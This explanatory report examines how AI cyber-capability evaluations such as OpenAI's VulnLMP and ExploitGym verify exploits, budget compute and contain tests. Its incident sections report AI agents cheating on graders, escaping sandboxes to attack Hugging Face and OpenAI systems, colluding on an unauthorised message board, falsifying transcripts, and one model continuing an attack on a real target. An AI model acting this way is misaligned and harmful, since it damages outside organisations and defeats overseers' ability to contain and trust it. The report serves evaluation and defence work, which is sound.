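Large computation budgets are affordable at current prices. AISI's runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one V8 sandbox escape found during Lee and colleagues' work, which would buy about 2,000 runs at AISI's average price. An attacker willing to pay that much for such a flaw could therefore afford far more attempts than a typical benchmark allows, although each run in a long campaign against a browser would cost more than one of AISI's.

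The price of computation may also fall while a model remains in use. Computation that only a government can afford when a laboratory tests the model may be affordable for a small group a year later. A conclusion that the model can't produce such exploits, if based on what attackers could afford at the time of the test, would then no longer hold, even though the model had not changed.

A laboratory cannot test every possible budget, so it needs a reason to stop. AISI describes a measure from Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at low budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as longer runs mostly prolong failures. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to measure ability without wasting money.

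Cost per success is less useful for ruling out the capability. An attacker who badly wants one exploit may spend past the point where cost per success is lowest, and the figure is undefined when no attempt has succeeded. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evidence that a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. In VulnLMP, OpenAI could check whether the number and quality of controlled primitives level off in the same way. If they were still increasing when a campaign ended, a longer campaign might have produced an exploit.

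### What OpenAI leaves out about its campaigns

OpenAI's April and July accounts of VulnLMP omit the number of tokens, the cost, the time spent on each target and the number of attempts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model had the resources of a hobbyist or of a government, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same budget as GPT-5.5.

Other evaluators publish such figures. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in mobile software, reports that 500 runs by five agents used about 3.7 billion input tokens, not counting stored text that the agents reread, and 52 million output tokens. The runs cost $6,973 in total, with a median of $10.95 each. In July, OpenAI plotted results against output tokens on two benchmarks of known flaws, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym. For ExploitGym, it also compared limits of two and six hours. It did not do this for VulnLMP, the only one of these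 tests it relied on to rule out Critical capability. AISI has called on evaluators to disclose limits on tokens, turns, cost and time so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a test that stopped too early.

OpenAI also says the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't say whether people or software supervised them. This matters because one of the two conditions for Critical requires a model to develop its exploits "without human intervention".

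If people redirected the campaigns, a successful exploit would not have shown that the model could work alone. OpenAI would have had to find out how much the human guidance contributed, perhaps by repeating the campaign without it. Human guidance would make a failure stronger evidence that the model cannot produce an exploit alone, because a model that fails with competent help is unlikely to succeed without it. But a supervisor might have steered the model away from a lead it would otherwise have exploited.

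If a program did the redirecting, the campaigns were autonomous and fit the wording of the threshold. The program's quality would then affect the result, as the rest of the harness does. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's main weakness was in deciding which leads to pursue in depth, turning crashes into controlled primitives, and recognising bugs that were of no further use. Supervising a campaign also involves deciding where to direct effort. If the supervising program made some of those decisions badly, it caused part of the model's apparent weakness, and an attacker with a better program might get further with the same model.

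## How verifiers decide whether an exploit works

A long campaign can end with many claims of success, which VulnLMP's verifiers have to judge without an answer key. The model looks more dangerous than it is if they accept false claims, or safer than it is if they miss a real exploit.

### Oracles in software testing

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program behaved correctly. An oracle for a program that sorts numbers is easy to write because it only has to check that the numbers come out in order and that none are missing. Lantern, the invented picture viewer, is harder to test because no simple rule defines what each picture should look like. But Lantern should never crash, whatever file it opens, so a tester can treat any crash as a bug.

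Automated bug-finding depends heavily on this cruder kind of oracle. A fuzzer cannot tell whether Lantern drew a picture correctly. It detects only crashes and the memory errors that sanitizers report, so it misses other flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives an example from V8, which compiles frequently used scripts into faster code while they run. A mistake in this compiler can produce wrong instructions without causing a memory error, so neither a crash check nor a sanitizer detects it.

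When a flaw is known, testers can also compare the program before and after the repair. In CyberGym, a benchmark of over a thousand known flaws, a model succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. An unknown flaw has no repaired version, so VulnLMP needs other evidence that a crash would help an attacker.

### From a lead to proof

OpenAI says VulnLMP uses "staged verifier oracles." The company describes what counts as weak and strong evidence but does not publish the individual checks. Lantern can illustrate how such stages might work.

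The first stage covers any abnormal event that occurs while the model tests the program, such as a crash, a sanitizer report or an unexpected exit. The verifier only needs to check that the event occurred. The model can treat the event as a lead to investigate, but it earns no credit as an exploit.

For stronger evidence, OpenAI requires reproducible artifacts and controls. An artifact is something another computer can run, such as a damaged picture and the command that opens it. A control is a comparison run. For example, a tester might open an undamaged picture of the same type, which should not cause a crash. The tester might then open the damaged picture in an ordinary copy of Lantern to check that the sanitizer did not cause the problem. If only the damaged picture causes a crash, and it does so in the ordinary copy too, the tester has confirmed a flaw, but it may only let an attacker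 shut Lantern down.

The strongest evidence is what OpenAI calls "verifier-owned proof" of impact or of a controlled primitive. The verifier could place a random number in a part of Lantern's memory that no picture should be able to read. The model submits a picture without seeing the number, and the verifier opens it in a fresh copy of the program. If the number comes back, the picture has made Lantern disclose its memory. To test whether an exploit can change memory, the verifier can choose a location and a new value during the run, then look for the value there. Passing either test confirms a primitive. Showing a larger impact, such as control of the user's files, would need a further check of the same kind.

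In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley use a random 32-bit number for the easier memory-reading test, which gives a model about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing it. They also send the results through a channel separate from the program's ordinary output, because otherwise a model could pass by printing the expected answer.

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacking model and its target on separate computers. The system attacks web applications and checks for eight kinds of effect, including reading a protected file and logging in without permission. For some of these, the target has to contact a listening program that the model's computer cannot reach, so the model cannot fake the contact.

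A model's own account of whether an exploit works is not enough. In the same work, the system wrote a script to attack a practice web page and included a test of whether the attack succeeded. The test reports failure only if the page returns one particular error message, so it would count an irrelevant response as a success. Models also sometimes cheat deliberately. OpenAI reports that AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber evaluations.

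### Feedback during the search

A verifier can give the model feedback as it works as well as grade the result. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes how CyberGym separates these uses. The model labels each submission as draft or final. After a draft, the verifier returns whether the program crashed, and the model can try again, but only the final submission affects the score. ExploitBench lets a model request a grade any number of times, and any ability it demonstrates once counts for the rest of the run.

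Some feedback is realistic, since an attacker can install the same software and see whether an exploit works. It also helps the model abandon bad ideas. In ULYSSES, several agents test different hypotheses at the same time, and the system uses the results to plan the next round. It produced verified exploits for 10 of 25 published flaws.

Every submission is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of worthless submissions, independently each time, a model that makes 300 of them has about a 95% chance of at least one false success. Real mistakes are often systematic, which is worse, because a model that finds one kind of misleading evidence that the verifier accepts can submit it again.

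Lee and Brumley reduce this risk by choosing new random values for every grading request and returning only a list of the abilities demonstrated, with no explanation. They also closed two loopholes in early prototypes, where a model could have read the secret values from a file or made V8 exit with the code that normally indicates a crash. An automated audit now checks the record of each run for signs of tampering, such as access to protected files.

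### When real exploits are rare

Even an accurate verifier can produce mostly false confirmations if real exploits are rare. Suppose a campaign generates 1,000 leads, only one of which gives an attacker real power. The verifier always recognises that one but wrongly confirms 1% of the others. It will make about ten false confirmations (999 × 0.01) alongside the correct one. Its precision, the share of confirmations that are correct, is then only about 9%:

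1 / (1 + 9.99) ≈ 0.09

More generally, let r be the share of leads that are real, s the share of real ones that the verifier confirms, and f the share of the others that it wrongly confirms. Then:

precision = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the confirmations to be correct, and to about 0.001% for 99% to be correct.

If a second stage had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first stage's, it would reduce the expected number of false confirmations from ten to about 0.1 and raise precision to about 91%. A second stage that depends on the same sanitizer as the first would help less. Each stage can also reject real exploits. If three independent stages each let through 90% of real exploits, about 73% pass all three.

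False confirmations are easier to correct than missed exploits. OpenAI's experts could examine eleven confirmed findings by hand, but they are unlikely to re-examine the other 989 leads. Missing an exploit is also the more serious error when the test is meant to rule out that a model can produce one.

### How three benchmarks grade known flaws

Known flaws let evaluators measure how often a verifier is wrong. The three known-flaw benchmarks that OpenAI reported in July start the model at different points and count different results as success.

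| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in OpenAI's runs | 41 in V8 | 869 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 183 in V8 and SpiderMonkey |
| What the model receives | A description and the patch | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | The relevant source files and the general type of flaw |
| What it must produce | As many of 16 abilities as possible | An exploit that runs code and retrieves a secret | An input that triggers the intended flaw |
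| How success is checked | Fixed automatic tests | The secret, then a judge of the route taken | Runs on three builds, then a language-model judge |
| Partial credit | Yes | No | No |

ExploitBench arranges its 16 abilities, which it calls flags, in five tiers. A model first has to reach the code that the patch changed, then make the vulnerable version behave differently from the repaired one. Next, it has to control memory inside V8's heap sandbox, then read and change memory outside the sandbox. In the last tier, the model redirects the program and runs its own code. The model can modify its working copy of V8, but the grader runs each submission on untouched copies.

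*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests only for the last of these steps. It places a newly generated secret, called a flag, where the model can obtain it only by running code with privileges it should not have. A language-model judge then reads the record of the run to determine whether the exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags across the 898 tasks in the published version, but only 120 counted as successes because it had captured the other 90 without using the intended flaw.

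To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled a sample of successful runs by hand. A judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 runs that they could classify. One using Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated flaws. Even with no errors in 58 runs, a judge's true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The two judges later agreed on 294 of 313 other successes, and people decided the remaining 19. Anthropic's judge was the only one used for the runs that Anthropic carried out with its own models.

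ExploitGym's main test also switches off standard defences, including V8's heap sandbox. When Wang and colleagues switched them back on and repeated the successful tasks, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21. The flag check worked equally well in both settings, but only the 21 successes are evidence that the model can exploit software in something close to its standard configuration.

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find and trigger a flaw, so success is closer to confirming that the flaw exists than to producing a working exploit. The grader runs each input on the vulnerable version of the software, a version with the relevant patch, and the latest version. A language-model judge then compares the three results with the location and type of the intended flaw.

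The larger version of SEC-bench Pro, with 344 flaws, provides unusually detailed error rates. Lee and colleagues ran six systems on every flaw, 2,064 runs in all, and compared their judge with two simpler rules. By their manual review, 464 runs had really succeeded. These are the totals across all systems and targets:

| Grading rule | Runs credited | Wrongly credited | Real successes missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
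| Any crash on the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean exit after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Three versions and a language-model judge | 455 | 4 | 13 |

Counting every crash as a success inflated the total by a quarter. The usual remedy is to count a crash only if the patched program exits cleanly, but this missed 44% of the real successes. Some patched programs ended with a harmless error, and others still crashed because the patch had left a related flaw in place. The strict rule also distorted the comparison between models. On V8, it counted 18 successes for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Opus 4.6, when the true figures were 49 and 23.

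All 17 of the judge's errors occurred on Linux tasks, which were not in the version OpenAI ran. Crash reports from the browser engines usually give the exact file and line, whereas Linux reports are harder to match to a particular flaw. The reviewers did not examine rejected inputs that never caused a crash, so these error rates do not cover effects that leave a program running.

The judge's precision of 99.1% also would not carry over to a search for unknown flaws. Only 117 of the 1,600 failed runs crashed the vulnerable version, and the judge wrongly credited four of them (3.4%). Leads in VulnLMP are mostly crashes and similar signs, so this error rate is more relevant than the rate across all failed runs. If only one of 1,000 leads were a real exploit, the judge would wrongly confirm about 34 others at that rate, and its precision would be about 3%.

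### What partial credit reveals

If a test only records whether a model ran its own code, a model that cannot trigger the flaw gets the same score as one that fails only at the last step. In Lee and Brumley's main test, none of the eight publicly available models used any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, but all eight reached the patched code on nearly every task. Four rarely got further than triggering the flaw. The other four controlled memory inside the heap sandbox on 10 to 16 flaws but almost never escaped it. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran its own code on 18 tasks, so at least those 18 were possible under the same limits.

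An average score can hide these differences. OpenAI's score for ExploitBench is the share of the 16 abilities that a model demonstrates over five runs, averaged across the flaws. The first two tiers contain five abilities, so a model could score 31% without controlling any memory. Adding the four abilities in the next tier would raise its score to 56%, still without leaving the heap sandbox. A model that demonstrated every ability on half the flaws and none on the rest would be far more dangerous than that model, but would score only 50%.

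Stage scores can also make separate successes look like progress towards one attack. Because ExploitBench records each ability once a model has shown it, a model can demonstrate one primitive, break it while working on the next, and still get credit for both. Only the final test requires the pieces to work together. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks intermediate results through successive revisions to see whether later edits damage them. In tests of four models, edits often failed to make progress or undid steps that had already worked. The models were also better at locating a failure than at repairing it.

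Zhang and colleagues included ten tasks in which models had to reproduce known flaws in real software. A result counted as a full match only if it had the right file format, reached the intended operation, affected the vulnerable version differently from the repaired one, and caused the expected crash. Models could meet some of these conditions separately, but no result met all four.

### Shortcuts that pass and real exploits that fail

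A verifier's results can overstate a model's ability if they include crashes that are real but depend on privileges an attacker would not yet have. An earlier version of SEC-bench Pro ran every Linux submission from an account with full control of the computer. Lee and colleagues reran GPT-5.5's 73 successes on flaws that ordinary users can reach, this time without those privileges, and 49 failed. The current version runs each submission with the privileges an attacker would start with.

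In earlier runs with internet access, models also looked up patches and, in one case, the original input that triggered the flaw. That input causes the crash the grader expects, so running it cannot show whether the model wrote it or found it online. Lee and colleagues found the searches in the run records and repeated the Linux tests offline.

ExploitGym's judge also checks how the model captured the flag, but it accepts only exploits of the assigned flaw, which would be too strict for VulnLMP. Some models in ExploitGym gave up on that flaw, then found and exploited another in the same program. ExploitGym rejects these exploits because it compares models on the same flaws, but a test for zero-days should accept them if the flaws are new. A captured flag alone does not prove discovery, because the model may remember a published flaw in an old version of the program.

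Verifiers also differ in how they treat unreliable exploits. ExploitBench requires success in three rounds out of three, so an exploit that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing on each submission, though the model can submit it again. SEC-bench Pro runs an input up to three times and needs only one crash, so an input that causes a crash half the time would pass that part of the test seven times out of eight. Lee and Brumley chose the stricter rule because they wanted to measure reliable exploits. An attacker with many potential victims might accept a lower success rate, although failed attempts could crash the victims' software and attract attention. OpenAI does not say how often an exploit must work for VulnLMP to count it as functional.

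Verifiers can also miss effects that their designers did not plan for. ExploitBench rejects an exploit if its final action runs in a secondary thread of the program or uses an existing helper program. ExploitGym can accept an exploit that uses a helper program if the exploit retrieves the secret and the judge finds that it used the intended flaw. Flaws in a program's rules may cause no memory error. According to OpenAI, Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered a database flaw that let users with read-only access change and delete data. A verifier that checks only for memory corruption would miss it. OpenAI's phrase "proof of impact" is broad enough to include such a flaw, but someone would have to build a check for it.

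A verifier may also discard a real flaw too early. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started with an input that crashed a debug build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary build. A verifier making a quick check would have dismissed the flaw as irrelevant to security, but GPT-5.4 turned it into an exploit that ran code in the ordinary build. The exploit failed once Wang and colleagues restored the usual defences, so the flaw was less serious than the exploit first suggested, though still more serious than the original crash indicated.

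### Verifiers that language models build

Building a check for every effect takes expert time, so some researchers have language models write the checks. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system whose agents start from a public record of a flaw, reconstruct the vulnerable software, write an exploit, and then write a verifier for it. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In an earlier project that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or nearly ten hours on each.

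A verifier written for a particular exploit may repeat that exploit's mistakes. CVE-GENIE reproduced one flaw that makes a program fail with a specific error when it processes certain text. A weak verifier that only searched the output for the error's name would accept a script that printed the name without running the program. CVE-GENIE uses additional agents to criticise and correct the work of the others. These critics can catch careless mistakes, but they are also language models and may share the same misunderstanding.

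Testers can check such a verifier on cases with known answers. It should accept a working exploit and reject both a harmless input and an exploit run against the repaired program. ULYSSES avoids part of the problem by fixing the eight effects and planting the secret evidence before the model begins its attack. That makes the verifier independent of the exploit, but limits it to effects that people anticipated. In its accounts of VulnLMP, OpenAI gives no error rates for the verifiers and does not say whether people or models wrote them.

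## Containing the test and reporting the flaws it finds

Testers can trust a verifier only if the model cannot tamper with it. A model that is good at breaking into software may also be able to escape the test environment and attack unrelated systems.

### Why the test is hazardous

A model being tested on its ability to produce zero-day exploits has much of what an intruder needs, including attack tools, a computer to run them on and days to work. Testers also remove some of the protections in the version customers use, because a model that refuses to attack looks less capable than it is. OpenAI runs its cyber evaluations without the automated filters that block dangerous requests in its products, and it lets some agents reason for far longer than those products allow.

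The test's goal adds to the danger because it rewards a model for getting past security barriers, and the test environment relies on such barriers too. If the assigned target is hard to exploit, attacking the computer that holds the answers may be easier. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the intended task.

Hard targets and long runs make such shortcuts more likely. ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. Some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during that month's break-in. Agents that used more tokens for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. VulnLMP's campaigns are long and target hardened software, so they carry the same risk.

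### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The models' sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had found and exploited a zero-day in this service and reached the internet.

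The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material about ExploitGym. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own evaluation four days later.

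OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. The responders took the service offline, blocked the known routes, and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

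METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or the later attack on OpenAI's network. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they note it.

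OpenAI's first account described the agents as looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the secret flags without solving the tasks. Based on ExploitGym's published paper, they expected a judge to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the version of the grader OpenAI used had no such check. The break-in could not have improved the agents' scores, and a flag obtained by cheating could have counted as a success.

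Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only on a small scale. A containment failure can therefore make the test results unreliable as well as harm outsiders. A judge that reads the transcript of a run needs a copy that the model cannot alter.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, automated monitors must read the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

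OpenAI had monitors of this kind before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI based this estimate on an attack it already understood, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a different kind of escape.

### Failures without a zero-day

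OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Machines that should have been offline were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, so the models did not need to escape it.

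According to their prompts, the models had no internet access and were in a simulation, so they initially treated real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, but a newer research model stopped. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

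The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a challenge it ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months.

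### What containment costs in realism

The most direct remedy is to disconnect the test from the internet. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports on an open letter in which 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask laboratories to do this by default for models able to carry out cyberattacks. Disconnecting makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can search the web, install new tools and read recent bug reports. The AI Security Institute had allowed internet access for this reason, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

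Disconnection should limit VulnLMP less than it would limit a test against live networks. Testers can run the browser on an isolated computer and copy its source code, documentation and common tools there in advance. But they cannot predict everything the model will need, and each service they add to supply it, such as OpenAI's package service, is another possible way out.

Isolating the agents from one another has a bigger drawback, because testing each one alone may underestimate the danger. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, and an attacker could let agents cooperate in the same way. Testers can restore some realism by letting agents share findings within a campaign through an approved channel, while blocking contact between campaigns.

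A monitor that only observes has little effect on the result, but one that can stop a run may do so because of a false alarm. False alarms are hard to avoid because the assigned work is itself an attack, and the monitor must distinguish attacks on the permitted browser from attacks on the computer that hosts it. If the monitor raised one false severe alarm per 1,000 hours of agent work, a campaign with 50 agents running for four days (4,800 hours) would have about five. If testers ended the campaign at the first false alarm and recorded a failure, they would underestimate the model. They should instead save the campaign's progress and resume, or leave the campaign out of the results.

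Of the containment measures, restoring a product's ordinary safeguards interferes most with the test. OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But safeguards that make a model refuse to attack can also prevent it from attacking the assigned target. A failure would then be weak evidence of what someone could do with the model after stealing it and removing the safeguards.

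Stating in the prompt exactly which systems the model may attack is an easier measure, and Anthropic thinks this might have prevented its incidents. But *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cyber security website, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of emergency shutdowns.

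Three US agencies published similar voluntary practices in October. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise operators to use each test computer only once, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find misconfigurations often. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want shutdown rules for when the monitor itself fails. None of these measures makes a model less likely to try to break out, so researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security will be enough.

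### From a verified flaw to a published fix

Even a perfectly contained test can find flaws that put users at risk. VulnLMP's targets are current software, so any new flaw the model finds also exists on users' computers. The risk remains even when the model fails to build a full exploit. GPT-5.5's controlled primitives fell short of a complete attack, but a better attacker might be able to turn them into one.

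The usual way to handle such flaws is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing it. If, for example, the verifier confirms that a picture file makes Lantern reveal its memory, a person should reproduce the result on the latest version, check whether the maintainers already know of the flaw, and assess its severity. The finder then privately sends the maintainers the smallest file that triggers the flaw and a list of affected versions. The maintainers confirm the problem, write and test a fix, and release an update. The finder publishes the details once users have had time to install the update.

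Finders often set a deadline after which they will publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed. This discourages maintainers from ignoring a report, but it exposes users to attack if the fix is late.

A public repair to open-source software can reveal the flaw it fixes. Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to escape from the sandbox of a program that runs other code. The model found a repair that developers had added to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began, and inferred that the installed version probably still had the flaw. It produced a working exploit within five hours of the repair's appearance, but the release containing the repair came out four days later. Maintainers can shorten this gap by preparing sensitive repairs privately and publishing the code and the update together.

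A model can also find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have to read each report, reproduce the problem and repair it without breaking anything else. Suppose Lantern's volunteers receive ten valid reports a week and can repair four. After 12 weeks, 72 flaws remain unrepaired. If the volunteers work through them in order, a new report waits 18 weeks for a repair, about five weeks past a 90-day deadline.

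False reports make the delay worse. If only one in eleven confirmed findings were real, as in the earlier example of a single-stage verifier, volunteers would spend most of their time on worthless reports. A laboratory can do much of this work itself by having its experts check each finding, merging duplicates, and sending a tested patch with each report. It could also send reports more slowly, starting with the most severe flaws. But unreported flaws would then accumulate, and an attacker with a similar model might find the same ones.

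### What a laboratory can publish

Until users have a fix, a laboratory has good reason to withhold the location of a flaw, the input that triggers it, and any exploit or partial exploit. Sometimes it should also withhold the product's name. Irregular reported all the flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found to the parties responsible for the software, but described them publicly only in general terms because some might still be unfixed.

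A laboratory could publish the facts needed to interpret a failed test, such as the number of projects, the token budget, the number of attempts and the severity scale, without helping anyone find a particular flaw. It could also publish how it selected the projects, although a very narrow rule might identify them. For example, only a few major browser engines exist, so publishing a result for "browser engines" would nearly identify the targets. Combining several kinds of software would avoid this.

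A laboratory can also safely publish its verifier's error rate, meaning how often it accepted false exploits and missed real ones in tests on known flaws. Publishing the verifier's full design may not be safe, because the agents in the July incident used ExploitGym's paper and public code to plan their cheating.

A laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of its report while the details must stay private. The hash is a short string computed from the text, which changes if the text changes but does not reveal its contents. When the laboratory releases the report after the fix, outsiders can check it against the hash to confirm that it has not been altered.

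Outside experts can also inspect the private records under an agreement about what they may publish. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they state in their account whether the redactions removed anything important. The same arrangement would let outsiders check the targets and verifiers behind a VulnLMP result before the flaws are fixed.

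## What OpenAI's runs found, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Cyber

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that its strongest model could not complete any critical-severity exploits against the hardened software it tested. By November, it had reported working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of one operating system. OpenAI also changed its tests during those months, so better models may not explain all of the difference.

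### GPT-5.5 and the choice of leads

GPT-5.5 kept its VulnLMP campaigns going for several days. OpenAI reports that in the strongest runs, the model found credible memory flaws in hardened targets and turned some of them into controlled primitives. It never built a full exploit chain on its own, and the verifiers confirmed no other Critical-level outcome. OpenAI took the primitives as a sign that much of vulnerability research can be automated, which supported a High rating, and took the lack of a full chain as evidence against a Critical rating.

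OpenAI does not say how many leads or primitives the model produced, or in how many targets.

According to OpenAI, the model's main bottleneck was "exploit development judgment" and not the breadth of its search. OpenAI uses the term to cover choosing leads, ruling out bugs of no further use, and converting crashes into primitives. Converting crashes is arguably a matter of technical skill, but the other two tasks require a researcher to make predictions before knowing what a flaw allows.

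A broader search would not have helped much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign against Lantern, the imaginary picture viewer, produces 100 different crashes, two of which an attacker could exploit, and the model has time to investigate ten. If it chooses at random, it has about a 19% chance of including at least one exploitable crash. A search twice as broad might produce 200 crashes, four of them exploitable, but the chance would still be about 19% because the model can investigate only ten. If the model could instead recognise and discard half of the useless crashes in the original 100, its chance would rise to about 36%.

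### GPT-5.6 Sol gets further with one flaw

OpenAI repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol for the July release. OpenAI describes the outcome, including the bottleneck, in almost the same words as in April, and again reports no full chain or other confirmed Critical outcome.

The clearest sign of progress comes from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program, which would let an attacker interrupt a service but not control it. Sol turned the same flaw into a controlled primitive. The flaw was therefore more serious than GPT-5.5's result suggested, and a verifier could have correctly recorded the earlier crash without revealing this. OpenAI does not say whether Sol found the flaw itself or started from GPT-5.5's crash. If it started from the crash, the example is evidence of better exploit development but not of better discovery.

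Sol also led in OpenAI's other tests. On ExploitGym, where models must write working exploits for known flaws, it had the best results for a given number of output tokens. Of the two smaller models released with Sol, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and Luna about as well as GPT-5.4.

OpenAI argued that Terra and Luna did not reach Critical because Sol had not, and both were smaller than Sol and did worse on simpler tests. It did not base their rating on VulnLMP campaigns of their own. Its main example of a simpler test was a set of 63 capture-the-flag puzzles, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved them even with a lot of computation. Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

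This saves the cost of two more sets of campaigns, and it is reasonable if skill at puzzles and skill at attacking hardened software rise together, as the ExploitGym results suggest they roughly do. However, a weaker model can still solve some tasks that a stronger one misses, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 showed on the SpiderMonkey flaws, and an attacker can make more attempts with a cheaper model for the same money. Neither point makes it likely that Terra or Luna was Critical, but any error in Sol's result would carry over to the conclusions about both models.

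### Astra crosses the threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, that it could not make the same claim about Astra. It published no scores at the time. Three and a half weeks later, it concluded that Astra was Critical.

The evidence in OpenAI's 1 September announcement varies in strength. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative, because the model may have memorized published exploits. Its lead over Sol on the 20 more recent V8 flaws is better evidence. Both models faced the same flaws, so a change of test cannot explain the gap. OpenAI says Astra also used far fewer output tokens.

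During that evaluation, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, although the task was to exploit already public flaws. ExploitGym's rules would have disqualified such a result, but it is stronger evidence about zero-days than a correct answer would be. OpenAI said it was reporting both flaws to the maintainers.

The strongest evidence comes from assessments led by human experts. Astra built a full exploit chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page file, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Sol produced a result of this kind in VulnLMP, which tested for one. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system into a chain that gave an ordinary user root access, which means full control of the machine. An attacker could in principle use the first chain to get in through the browser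 and the second to take over the computer. OpenAI does not say whether both chains worked on the same machine.

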